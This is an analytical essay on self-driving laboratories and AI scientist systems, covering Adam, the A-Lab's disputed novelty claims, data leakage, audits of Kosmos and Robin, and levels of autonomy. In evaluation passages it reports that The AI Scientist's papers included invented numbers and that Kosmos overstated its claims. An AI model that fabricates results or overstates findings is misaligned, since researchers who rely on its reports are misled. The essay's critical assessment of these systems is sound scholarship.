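Tobias and Wahab distinguish choosing the search space, meaning which variables the system may change and within what limits, from choosing the next experiment within that space. In most self-driving laboratories, people choose the space and a computer chooses the experiments. The yeast robot could choose among 360 experiments, but it could not order a chemical beyond the nine it had. The enzyme platform can choose among millions of substitutions, but more rounds won't help if the enzyme needs a different metal ion and nobody has made that an option.

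The instruments also limit the hypotheses. Gower and colleagues point out that a robot scientist whose model leads to hypotheses it cannot test will do nothing. They think Adam succeeded partly because its designers left out facts that could have led to such hypotheses. This was good engineering, but it required people to know in advance which hypotheses the equipment could test.

Choosing what to optimise is often the most consequential decision. If a laboratory optimises a drug for activity alone, the algorithm may choose a compound that is poisonous or impossible to manufacture. People can add these requirements as further measurements if they think of them. Musslick and colleagues argue that some scientific goals are hard to handle this way, because scientists disagree about what makes one model better than another and can't turn their preferences into a number.

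### Does optimisation count as science?

King distinguishes self-driving laboratories from AI scientists. A self-driving laboratory can optimise for a goal without stating a hypothesis. An AI scientist, in King's sense, uses background knowledge to explain observations, derives consequences from its explanations and chooses experiments that distinguish between the explanations. King traces AI scientists back to Adam and self-driving laboratories back to Eve. The link to Eve is doubtful, because Tobias and Wahab describe a system from 1988 that already adjusted the ingredients and timing of chemical reactions in response to its own measurements.

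Tobias and Wahab don't draw King's distinction. They treat "robot scientist", "AI scientist" and "self-driving lab" as names for the same kind of system, and rate Adam and Eve at the same level of autonomy, four out of five. The 2015 paper on Eve, which King co-wrote, also supports a broader view, as it describes each formula linking a compound's structure to its activity as a hypothesis that Eve tests on new compounds. By that standard, every Bayesian optimiser tests hypotheses, since its model makes predictions that experiments can contradict.

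Murphy rejects the distinction for a more radical reason, arguing that many fields, including biology, have no small set of laws from which everything else follows, so scientists should stop looking for such laws and build models that predict well. If Murphy is right, a machine that chooses experiments to improve a predictive model is doing the field's main work.

The disagreement is about whether science has to explain. Musslick and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on the purpose: engineers may need only prediction and control, whereas researchers in basic science also want to understand. This seems right, and it offers a useful way to distinguish the two goals without ranking them. A biologist can use the claim "this gene codes for this enzyme" in work on a different problem. The result "this variant is 26 times as active" is valuable to someone who needs the enzyme, but by itself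 it gives no reason to expect the same substitution to work elsewhere.

The objection that people set the goal in optimisation is weaker, because it applies equally to the first robot scientist. King's group chose the robot's question, its chemicals and the form of every hypothesis. Most graduate students also work on questions that someone else chose, and they are still doing science.

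## Judging results and revising hypotheses

A result that contradicts a prediction doesn't by itself show what is wrong. When the 2004 yeast robot recorded no growth, the gene deletion might have stopped the yeast from growing, or the robot might have misread the plate, as it did about a quarter of the time. A program that revises its hypotheses has to estimate how likely each explanation is.

### The Duhem problem

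This difficulty is named after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who described it in 1906. A hypothesis makes predictions only when combined with other assumptions. The rule that fat-soluble compounds kill aphids predicts a death only if we assume that the sample is pure and the dose reaches the insect. If the aphid lives, the chemist can deduce that either the rule or one of these assumptions is false, but not which.

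When a prediction fails, the same thing isn't always to blame. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and blamed an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had calculated. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. This time Newton's theory was at fault, and Einstein's general relativity accounted for the discrepancy in 1915.

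Duhem thought that logic couldn't settle such cases and that scientists had to rely on "good sense", which would be hard to program. Bayes's rule can do part of the job, because it says how much a result should change each belief:

P(H | result) = P(H) × P(result | H) / P(result)

Suppose a chemist thinks there is an even chance that a compound blocks an enzyme. The chemist tests it with an assay, a laboratory procedure that should read positive if the enzyme is blocked. The assay gives the right answer when it works and always reads negative when it doesn't. The table shows 1,000 such tests for two assays, one that works 80% of the time and one that works half the time.

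| | Works 80% of the time | Works 50% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compound blocks the enzyme, assay reads positive | 400 | 250 |
| Compound blocks the enzyme, assay reads negative | 100 | 250 |
| Compound doesn't block it, assay reads negative | 500 | 500 |
| Belief in the hypothesis after a negative result | 100/600 = 0.17 | 250/750 = 0.33 |
| Belief that the assay was working | 400/600 = 0.67 | 250/750 = 0.33 |

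With the better assay, a negative result lowers belief in the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.17 and belief in the assay from 0.8 to 0.67. With the worse assay, the remaining belief in the hypothesis is twice as high. A program that assumed the assay always works would drop the hypothesis.

The reliability figure often comes from an expert's experience. A technician who has run an assay for years may know that it fails when the reagents are old, and may never have written this down. But a laboratory can also measure reliability with a control, a compound known to block the enzyme. If the control reads positive, the assay works and the hypothesis is false. If it reads negative, the assay is broken and belief in the hypothesis goes back to 0.5.

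Repeating the test on the same assay is much less useful than running it on a different one. If a broken assay stays broken, further negative results from it leave belief at 0.17. A negative result from a different assay that is just as reliable and fails for unrelated reasons lowers belief to 0.04.

Programs can do all of this arithmetic. King reports that Adam revised the probabilities of its competing hypotheses based on its own experiments. But someone has to think of a fault before anyone can run a control for it.

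### How the A-Lab made and identified materials

Positive results can mislead too. By Bayes's rule, a positive result is good evidence only if it would have been unlikely had the hypothesis been false. The best-known dispute about an automated laboratory turned on this point. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, described the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. They gave it 58 target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly so, and that were missing from the main archive of known crystals. For each target, the laboratory worked as follows:

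1. Programs trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients and a temperature.
2. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction.
3. Learning programs worked out from the X-ray pattern which compounds the product contained, and a second automatic procedure checked their answer.
4. If the target made up no more than half of the product, an active-learning program proposed a different recipe.

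Over 17 days the A-Lab tried 355 recipes, and 37% of them produced their target. Szymanski and colleagues reported that it had made 41 of its 58 target compounds, 35 of them from the literature-based recipes alone.

The active-learning program improved the yield for nine targets. It assumed that solid ingredients react two at a time, and that a reaction tends to stall if an intermediate has little energy left to release in forming the target. For one calcium iron phosphate, the first recipes formed intermediates with 8 units of energy left. The program found a route through an intermediate with 77 units left, and the yield rose by about 70%.

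When a recipe failed, this program could only treat the recipe as the cause. After the run, the researchers considered other explanations for the 17 failures. They attributed 11 to slow reactions, and made two of those targets by regrinding the powder by hand and heating it to a higher temperature. For three others, they suspected the calculations. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, for example, gave LaMnO₃ instead. The calculations had rated LaMnO₃ as highly unstable, but chemists have often made it. If the calculations were wrong about LaMnO₃, the target was probably never stable. The program could not reach that conclusion because its designers had not let it revise its estimate of the target's stability.

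### The dispute over what it had made

A crystalline powder reflects X-rays strongly at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, which gives a pattern of peaks. To identify the powder, chemists use Rietveld refinement, in which they propose a structure, calculate its pattern and adjust the details until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as well as possible. Even a wrong structure has a best fit, so somebody has to judge whether the fit is good enough and whether another structure would fit equally well.

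Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the A-Lab's products one by one and concluded that none was new. Their main objection was that the calculations covered only ordered crystals, in which each kind of atom has its own positions. In many crystals, two kinds of atom instead share the same set of positions at random. Many of the A-Lab's targets were ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in this disordered form.

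Leeman and colleagues argued, for example, that if the magnesium and nickel atoms in Mg₃NiO₄ were ordered, the diffraction pattern would have extra peaks, including one near 21 degrees, and the sample's pattern had none. They also compared the size of the crystal's repeating unit with those of two familiar oxides.

| Crystal | Length of the repeating unit (ångströms) |
| --- | --- |
| Magnesium oxide | 4.214 |
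| The A-Lab's sample | 4.203 |
| Nickel oxide | 4.172 |

The sample lies a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, as expected for a random mixture with one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms. Chemists have studied such mixtures for many years.

For another group of targets, X-rays could hardly distinguish ordered from disordered forms. Tin and antimony atoms scatter X-rays almost equally, so the two forms of one lead compound have nearly identical patterns, and the measured pattern barely changes the probability of either. Chemists had already reported the disordered form in the 1980s, so without evidence of order, it is the more likely one.

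Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four types of error in 35 of the 36 products that the A-Lab's team had classed as full successes.

| Error | Number of the 36 products |
| --- | --- |
| The calculated pattern fitted the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The team had fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence of order, although a disordered version was known | 24 |
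| The archive already contained the compound | 3 |

They traced much of this to looking only for evidence that the target was present. Because so many materials are already known, they argued, a laboratory must also check whether a known compound or leftover ingredients would explain the pattern. This sometimes takes specific chemical knowledge. For example, the pattern of one supposedly new compound of potassium, manganese and oxygen resembled that of a known compound that forms when potassium permanganate breaks down above 800°C. The A-Lab had heated its ingredients to 1,000°C, so the known compound was a likely product.

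Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs and didn't claim that their fits were definitive. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, had already replied to an earlier version of the criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), Ceder accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, thought the approach deserved publication in a leading journal, and added that a knowledgeable human would have to analyse the data until programs could allow for atoms sharing positions.

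In 2026, *Nature* published a correction to the A-Lab paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic" instead of "novel" materials. They also re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked this work. The re-analysis confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and left four undecided. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the amended result as 36 compounds made from 57 targets, a success rate of 63%.

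The correction upholds most of the identifications but drops the claim of scientific novelty. Part of the remaining disagreement may be about what counts as making the target. When an ordered structure fitted badly and the team suspected disorder, they fitted a disordered version and still counted the result as a success. That standard is reasonable for testing whether a robot can make a chosen combination of elements, but Leeman's is the right one for judging whether the robot has discovered a material.

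People still run the A-Lab in 2026, but their work has changed. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes an AI agent that interprets the results and proposes the next round, while people set the direction of research and improve the machines. If a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it remotely. The laboratory works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. A newer version handles materials that react with air. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) calls this version's synthesis autonomous but its X-ray and electrical measurements "semi-automated".

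### Data leakage

The A-Lab's correction also removed a compound that the team had mistakenly included in the training data. This is a small example of data leakage, in which information that should be reserved for testing gets into a program's training data. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* compares leakage to giving students the answers before an exam.

Suppose a program memorises its training compounds and guesses at random about all others. A researcher tests it on 200 compounds, half of which are also in the training data under different names. The program gets those 100 right and about 50 of the others, so it scores about 75%. It would score about 50% on compounds it has never seen.

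Software can find duplicates like these if it recognises that two names mean the same chemical. Other leaks are hard to notice without knowing the subject. Suppose a program learns to predict which patients have high blood pressure from records that list the drugs they take. It may do very well by looking for blood pressure drugs, but it would be useless for patients whom no doctor has diagnosed. No patient appears in both the training data and the test, so a search for duplicates would not reveal the problem, and someone has to know what the drugs are for to spot it.

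Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found leakage in 17 fields that had adopted machine learning, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* listed 648 affected papers in 30 fields. One prominent cancer paper in *Nature* had collected over 600 citations before anyone found its leak. These figures count only the errors that people have found, and they rose partly because people searched more. Jerdee (2025), in *The Hunt for Data Leakage Reviews*, notes that nobody has robustly measured how common such errors are.

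Information about a test can also leak gradually, as many researchers keep adjusting their programs to do better on it. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) cites a study that collected new pictures for a standard image test and found that programs scored 4% to 15% lower on them than on the old ones. Gencoglu and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers had fitted their programs to the old test, but they also mention a similar study in which slightly harder pictures seemed to explain the drop. This is the Duhem problem again, because researchers can't tell from the lower score alone whether the programs or the new pictures are responsible.

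### How often an AI agent's conclusions are right

Language-model agents now analyse data and write up their conclusions, and scientists have checked some of these conclusions line by line. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of the same name made by the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives the agent a dataset and a research goal, and for up to 12 hours it repeatedly analyses the data, searches the literature and proposes hypotheses. In an average run it reads 1,500 papers and runs 42,000 lines of code. It then writes reports in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of code.

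The team asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The experts couldn't see Kosmos's code or citations, and had to repeat the analysis or find support in the literature. The counts in this table are calculated from the team's published percentages.

| Type of statement | Accurate |
| --- | --- |
| Results of data analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Claims from the literature | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
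| Interpretations that combine the two | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |
| All | 81 of 102 (79.4%) |

Each discovery that Kosmos reports rests on about 25 claims, so a reader should expect about five to be wrong. Interpretation statements were the least accurate type, but only 19 were evaluated, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to mistake statistically significant results for scientifically valuable ones. Evaluators also noted that it overstates its claims.

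In one of its successes, Kosmos also drew a conclusion that its data couldn't support. It received measurements of chemicals in the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled, a state that protects the brain from injury. Kosmos found that the cooled brains seemed to be recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, which matched the researchers' own conclusion. But it also ruled out the possibility that the brains were making more of these building blocks from scratch. The data gave only the amount of each chemical at a single moment, and measuring how fast a cell makes something takes readings over time.

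Outside researchers have also audited Kosmos. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation and cancer by comparing the genes it named with genes drawn at random.

| Hypothesis | Comparison with random genes | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation | 76% of random sets of five did at least as well | false |
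| Activity of the gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation turns down one group of genes | 34% of random genes did at least as well | not supported |
| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation turns up another group of genes | 0.4% of random genes did at least as well | well supported |
| Twelve genes predict whether prostate cancer returns | better than 98% of random sets on one measure, ordinary on another | uncertain |

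OGT and CDO1 belonged to the same hypothesis. These verdicts are a little too firm, both for and against the hypotheses. The data for the DNA-repair hypothesis covered only four cell types. Four items can be ranked in 24 ways, so either a perfect match or a perfect reversal would occur by chance one time in 12. The test had little chance of succeeding, so its failure is weak evidence against the hypothesis.

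The CDO1 result has the opposite weakness. If 0.4% of genes do as well as CDO1, a search through 10,000 genes would find about 40 of them. CDO1's high rank is therefore impressive only if Kosmos had some other reason to choose it. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that using the same data as Kosmos is a limitation. Testing CDO1 on new cell types would settle the matter.

In *OpenScientist*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) had an agent generate hypotheses about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and the hypotheses held up in a separate group of patients. They also gave the agent a randomised control with nothing real to find, and it distinguished the control from the real data. Counting the agent's plausible statements would not have revealed this ability.

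### Can machines do the checking?

Mitchener and colleagues write that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and significant. But machines may take over the tasks involved in checking too, as proof checkers already do in mathematics. In laboratory science, the main proposals are to have other agents criticise the work, to design experiments that could refute it, to replicate results with robots and to improve measurement.

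*InsightPro* (2026) tests how well an AI critic agrees with people. Three experts scored 72 research ideas without knowing which system had produced them, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored the same ideas. The experts' scores had a correlation of 0.57 with one another and 0.59 with GPT-6 Astra's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-6 Astra matched the experts on every quality except soundness, which they also found hardest to agree on. The test covered ideas, not results, and GPT-6 Astra had generated those ideas. An agent that checks the work of a copy of itself may miss the same errors. Scripps AI Enablement's *The autonomous AI scientist landscape* lists several 2026 systems designed to reduce this problem, for example by having a different model criticise the work. It rates their evidence as benchmark results only.

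Designing a program to look for its own mistakes has worked in at least one laboratory. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs experiments it predicts will fail as well as ones it predicts will succeed. The agent grew thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a common battery material. After 18 experiments, it had found that good crystals form only above a sharp temperature threshold, with the best results between 650°C and 690°C. An agent that tried only promising temperatures could have made equally good films without finding the threshold. This answers part of Leeman's complaint about one-sided testing, although the agent tested its ideas about temperature, not whether it had made a different substance.

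Machines can also detect some of the errors a technician would know to look for. Robots in most self-driving laboratories don't check whether their movements succeeded, so a misplaced sample can look like a failed hypothesis. Chemspeed's *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026) describes a module that inspects the robot's work using a model trained on images and text, and adapts when it finds an error.

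The most direct evidence on replication comes from Eve. In 2022 Katherine Roper, Ross King and colleagues used software to extract claims about breast cancer from over 12,000 papers, and selected 74 about how drugs change the activity of genes. Two teams tested these on Eve with two types of cancer cell. They found significant evidence that 43 of the results were repeatable in the same laboratory, but only 22 were reproducible across teams and conditions. Some results may hold only in the cells the original researchers used, so the failures don't show that the papers were wrong. Eve made the testing much easier, but people still had to choose which claims were worth testing and interpret the failures.

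Replication would not help with the A-Lab's four undecided compounds, because the doubt is about what X-ray diffraction alone can show, but another instrument might. Leeman and colleagues list several that measure which elements a sample contains. These average over the whole sample, which can mislead if it is a mixture, and they would give the same reading for an ordered and a disordered crystal with the same formula. A program could calculate which instrument would best separate two explanations, using the same scores that robot scientists use to choose experiments, but only if the known, disordered compound is among the explanations it compares.

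## Systems that run the whole loop, and what people still do in them

A program that automates one step of the loop needs a person to supply the results of the previous step. Adam, Robin and The AI Scientist join most of the steps. Adam studied yeast genes, Robin looked for drugs to treat an eye disease, and The AI Scientist does machine-learning research. Their builders presented all three as automating scientific discovery, but each system left different jobs to people. The systems differ in who chose the problem, who set the range of hypotheses and actions, who ran the experiments and who checked the results.

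### Adam

Adam was the fully automated successor of the 2004 yeast robot, and Ross King's group reported its main results in 2009. The earlier robot had rediscovered what biologists already knew about certain genes. The group gave Adam a question that seemed to have no known answer, namely which genes encode yeast's orphan enzymes. These are enzymes that biologists expected to exist because of the reactions they believed take place in yeast, but whose genes nobody had found.

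Before Adam could start, the group had to put eight components in place:

1. a logical model of yeast metabolism, covering about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals
2. a general database of genes and proteins involved in metabolism
3. software that proposes which genes might code for an orphan enzyme
4. software that deduces experiments to test each proposal
5. software that plans and designs the experiments
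6. software that runs the robots and records what they do
7. software that turns the measurements into growth curves and analyses them
8. software that works out whether the results support the hypothesis

Adam proposed candidate genes by searching yeast for genes similar in sequence to those that code for the same enzyme in other species. It then grew a strain that lacked the candidate gene beside normal yeast, with and without chemicals related to the missing reaction. If the gene codes for the enzyme, the chemicals should affect the two strains differently. The robot could start more than 1,000 experiments a day and measured each at least every half hour, so it could detect small differences in growth.

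The group wrote that once these components existed, cycles of simple experiments needed no further human thought. A technician still had to refill supplies and remove waste, and the group advised keeping one nearby because the hardware and software were brittle.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes. For each, it estimated how often randomly relabelled growth data would separate the two strains as well as the real data did. The group counted a hypothesis as confirmed if this happened less than 5% of the time, then searched the literature by hand for earlier evidence. The counts below come from their list of the 20 hypotheses.

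| | Earlier evidence in its favour | No earlier evidence | Probably wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam's test supported it | 5 | 12 | 1 | 18 |
| Adam's test did not | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 13 | 1 | 20 |

The case that Adam made discoveries rests on the 12 hypotheses it confirmed that had no earlier evidence. The six with earlier evidence concerned enzymes that Adam treated as orphans only because its database was incomplete. The group used these six to check the method, since Adam had no access to the answers, and its tests supported five of them.

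The probable error concerned the gene BCY1, and Adam's evidence for it was among the strongest of the 20. Random relabelling matched it in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tries. But biologists had already shown that BCY1 codes for a protein that restrains a signalling enzyme, which could explain the altered growth without any link to the orphan enzyme. A growth test can show that a gene matters under certain conditions, but not that it codes for a particular enzyme. The same weakness could affect some of the other 12.

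For this reason, the group also tested one enzyme directly. Adam had linked three genes to an enzyme that yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine. The researchers purified the protein that each gene codes for, and all three carried out the enzyme's reaction in a test tube. One of the three genes already had evidence in the literature, so these manual tests confirmed two of the 12 new hypotheses, while the other ten rested on growth data.

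The lysine enzyme had puzzled biologists for 50 years, probably because several genes do overlapping work. A strain that lacks one of them can rely on the others and grow almost normally. Detecting the remaining difference in growth takes many accurate measurements, which are tedious for people to make but easy for a robot.

King's group anticipated the objection that Adam's discoveries were already implicit in the way people had set up the problem. They called it Lady Lovelace's objection, after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions to originate anything". They accepted that Adam's knowledge was modest, but said it was not trivial because it helped clarify the lysine puzzle.

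If any of 1,200 genes might code for any of 13 enzymes, there are 15,600 possible pairings. The set-up contained all of them but didn't mark the true ones, so Adam still had to find out which those were. It picked 20 and tested them, and the results went against two.

The objection is much stronger when it concerns the form of the hypotheses. Adam's model covered only metabolism, so it could express the hypothesis that BCY1 codes for an enzyme, but not that BCY1 affects growth through signalling. A person who knew about signalling had to supply that explanation.

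### Robin

Robin comes from FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco that also produced the team behind Kosmos. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, describe a set of language-model agents. Crow writes short literature summaries, Falcon writes long ones, and Finch analyses data. They work in this order:

1. A person types in the name of a disease.
2. Crow searches the literature. Robin proposes ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, with a laboratory test for each.
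3. A language model that acts as judge compares the proposals in pairs, and Robin goes ahead with the winner.
4. Robin proposes 30 drugs that might do well in the chosen test. Falcon reports on each, and the judge ranks them.
5. People choose drugs from the top of the list, run the experiments and upload the data, with an instruction about the type of analysis they want.
6. Finch writes and runs the analysis code. Its results vary from run to run, so Robin can launch ten separate analyses and look for a consensus.
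7. Robin uses the results to suggest follow-up experiments and a new list of drugs.

Robin turns the judge's choices into a ranking with essentially the same formula that Co-Scientist uses for its Elo ratings. The judge compares all 45 pairs of mechanisms. For 30 drugs there are 435 pairs, so the judge compares a random 300 of them, an average of 20 comparisons for each drug.

Domain experts compared pairs of Robin's drug proposals, and another language model turned their choices into instructions for the judge. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten proposals were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice the overlap expected by chance. When the same pair came up again, the judge repeated its choice 88% of the time, and the experts repeated theirs 61% of the time. Random choices would match half the time, so the experts' preferences were a noisy target for the judge.

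FutureHouse tried Robin on dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. In this disease, a layer of cells at the back of the eye does a poor job of swallowing and digesting the debris that light-sensing cells shed, a process called phagocytosis. Robin proposed looking for drugs that speed it up. The team tested the top five candidates, and one, Y-27632, sped up phagocytosis. It blocks Rho kinase, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. Robin then suggested measuring which genes the drug switches on, and Finch found that the drug had tripled the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells.

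In a second round, the team tested ten more of Robin's suggestions. The best was ripasudil, another Rho kinase blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Nobody had proposed it for the dry form of the disease, but the idea built on published work. Robin's search had found one paper showing that Y-27632 helps sluggish cells from human donors swallow debris, and researchers had already suggested this class of drug for the wet form.

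The size of ripasudil's effect is uncertain. Finch calculated that it increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, but a person who analysed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. The person also subtracted background signal, but Ghareeb and colleagues describe that correction as minimal, so it doesn't explain the gap. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts confirmed Finch's conclusions. That is fair for the direction of the effect, but the difference in size would matter a great deal to a drug developer.

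The claim that ripasudil beat Y-27632 is also weak. For each drug the team used the highest concentration they found in the literature, so the dose of ripasudil was five times that of Y-27632. Ghareeb and colleagues say that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

People did more in this project than handle the cells. Robin recommended using debris from light-sensing cells in the test, but the team used fluorescent beads because they were available. Experts had to write careful instructions before Finch's analyses became reliable. The team also noticed that Robin nearly always used its tools in the same order, so they replaced the flexible agent with a fixed program in which people set the order of the scientific steps.

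FutureHouse's claims about its Robin system became more modest over time. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that people carried out the physical experiments but that the intellectual framework was "entirely AI-driven". The 2025 preprint claimed that Robin automated the key intellectual steps of science and had found a new treatment. *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery*, the version *Nature* published in May 2026, claimed that Robin fully automates hypothesis generation and data analysis in experimental biology and had found "promising therapeutic candidates".

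The *Nature* version has stronger evidence, because the team repeated the tests in human retinal cells grown from stem cells. It also adds the compound KL001, which acts on the cells' daily clock, a mechanism that the team believes nobody had proposed for this disease. In this work, the team did not test either drug against the disease in animals or patients. According to Nature Asia, *Nature* published the Robin and Co-Scientist papers alongside an editorial titled "Why AI cannot do good science without humans".

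Robin used language models from early 2025, which are now far behind the best ones. The same design would probably produce better hypotheses with a current model, but people would still have to grow the cells for the experiments.

### The AI Scientist

Machine-learning experiments consist of running code, so a program can close the loop without a robot. The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners released in 2024, was the first well-known attempt. People gave it a small working program, such as one that trains a miniature language model. It then proposed changes to the program, searched for earlier papers on the same idea, edited and ran the code, plotted the results and wrote a paper. A separate language model reviewed the paper using a conference's guidelines. Shah (2026), in *In Defense of (Human-led) Science*, puts the cost at about fifteen dollars and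 worries that people will conclude that science can be "manufactured at scale".

When Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart tried the system in 2025, the papers it produced were poor. Coding errors stopped 42% of its experiments, it presented some standard techniques as new, and some papers contained invented numbers. Running it also took about three and a half hours of human work.

King is concerned instead that the 2024 system's insights were mostly incremental and stayed close to the code people had given it. A system that starts from a program for training small language models will find slightly different ways of training them. King adds that producing papers automatically isn't the same as having scientific insight.

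Sakana's second version, from 2025, no longer needed starting code. The company submitted three papers the system had written to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. The paper reported that a method for helping neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways had not worked.

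This was better evidence than a review by another language model, because the reviewers were people who did not know whether a given paper was AI-generated. But people had chosen the broad topic and which papers to submit. Workshops also accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference, and Sakana judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

### OpenAI's research agents

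By late 2026 the leading laboratories were using agents in their own research, which gives a better idea of what agents can now do in this field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents help the company's researchers. It groups tasks by how long they would take a person, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the share that agents completed without human help.

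| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs a finished model to answer users.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they give to agents, so the figures don't measure improvements in the agents alone. For example, if agents always completed 60% of routine tasks and 10% of the rest, their overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% as routine tasks grew from 26% to 72% of the total. The table could equally understate progress, because people who find that an agent can handle routine work tend to give it harder work next.

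In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and said in a survey that they would give up 40% of their team's staff before giving up the agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI nevertheless told readers that "humans are still central to AI development". One reason is that researchers still decide what the tasks should be. The company measured success on tasks that researchers had already separated from a larger project and handed over, so its figures leave out that work.

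### Comparing the systems

| | Adam | Robin | The AI Scientist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the problem? | people | people chose the disease, Robin the mechanism | people chose the research area, the system the idea |
| What could the hypotheses be? | any pairing of a yeast gene with an enzyme | drugs that might act on the mechanism | in 2024, changes to a program that people had written |
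| What could the system do? | grow yeast strains with added chemicals | search the literature, propose tests, analyse data | search the literature, edit and run code, write papers |
| Who ran the experiments? | robots, with a technician's help | people | a computer |
| Who checked the results? | people, by reading the literature and testing three genes | people, by reanalysing the data and using other cells | a language model, then outside researchers and workshop reviewers |

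King proposes six levels of autonomy for such systems, based on how much people intervene. The last column of this table lists the systems' levels under his definitions.

| Level | What the system does | What people do | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: none | calculates or searches on request | formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions | ordinary statistics software |
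| 1: task | completes one bounded task | define the task and interpret the result | OpenAI's agents, on the tasks measured |
| 2: workflow | joins several tasks, and may propose hypotheses or experiments | select, approve and carry information between steps | Robin, Co-Scientist |
| 3: closed loop | chooses and runs experiments and updates a model, within a set question | set the goal, the possible actions and the limits | Adam, Eve, the A-Lab, The AI Scientist |
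| 4: research programme | forms its own smaller questions, and runs and reports a whole programme in a broad field | set general goals, resources, ethical limits and review points | none fully |
| 5: open-ended | identifies important problems and invents concepts and methods | take no part in the discovery process | none |

Robin ranks below Adam here, although it has far more freedom in forming hypotheses. It worked out a mechanism to study and suggested a follow-up experiment, which are parts of Level 4, but it is at Level 2 because people had to run the tests and return the data. If FutureHouse connected Robin to a laboratory robot that could run its cell tests, Robin would move up a level with the same hypotheses. The AI Scientist also has some features of Level 4, since it chooses its own idea within a field and writes up the results.

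King notes that the levels measure only human intervention, so a Level 3 system could make an important discovery while a Level 5 system produces trivial or wrong results. He therefore wants capability, generality and reliability reported separately. The AI Scientist, for example, ran with less human involvement than Robin, but Robin's results were more valuable.

### Is integration the remaining problem?

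According to King, the remaining problem is to connect the components of science, and the system can fail at any link between them. A sound hypothesis may lead to a badly designed experiment, a robot may receive the right command but drop the sample, and a correct statistical analysis may answer the wrong question.

OpenAI's figures illustrate how quickly such failures add up. Suppose a project consists of five tasks, each depending on the one before, and agents complete each task 46% of the time. If the failures are independent and nobody steps in, the agents will finish the project about 2% of the time. At the March rate of 23%, they would finish it about 0.06% of the time. Doubling the success rate on each task therefore makes the project 32 times as likely to succeed. This supports King's emphasis on integration, and means a long loop can seem hopeless until shortly before it starts to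 work.

In *AI cannot automate science* (Social Science Space, 2026), a philosopher argues that AI is still far from automating science and may never do so, partly because systems without common sense recommend unrealistic or irrelevant experiments. On this view, connecting the components better won't help, because none of them decides which questions are worth asking.

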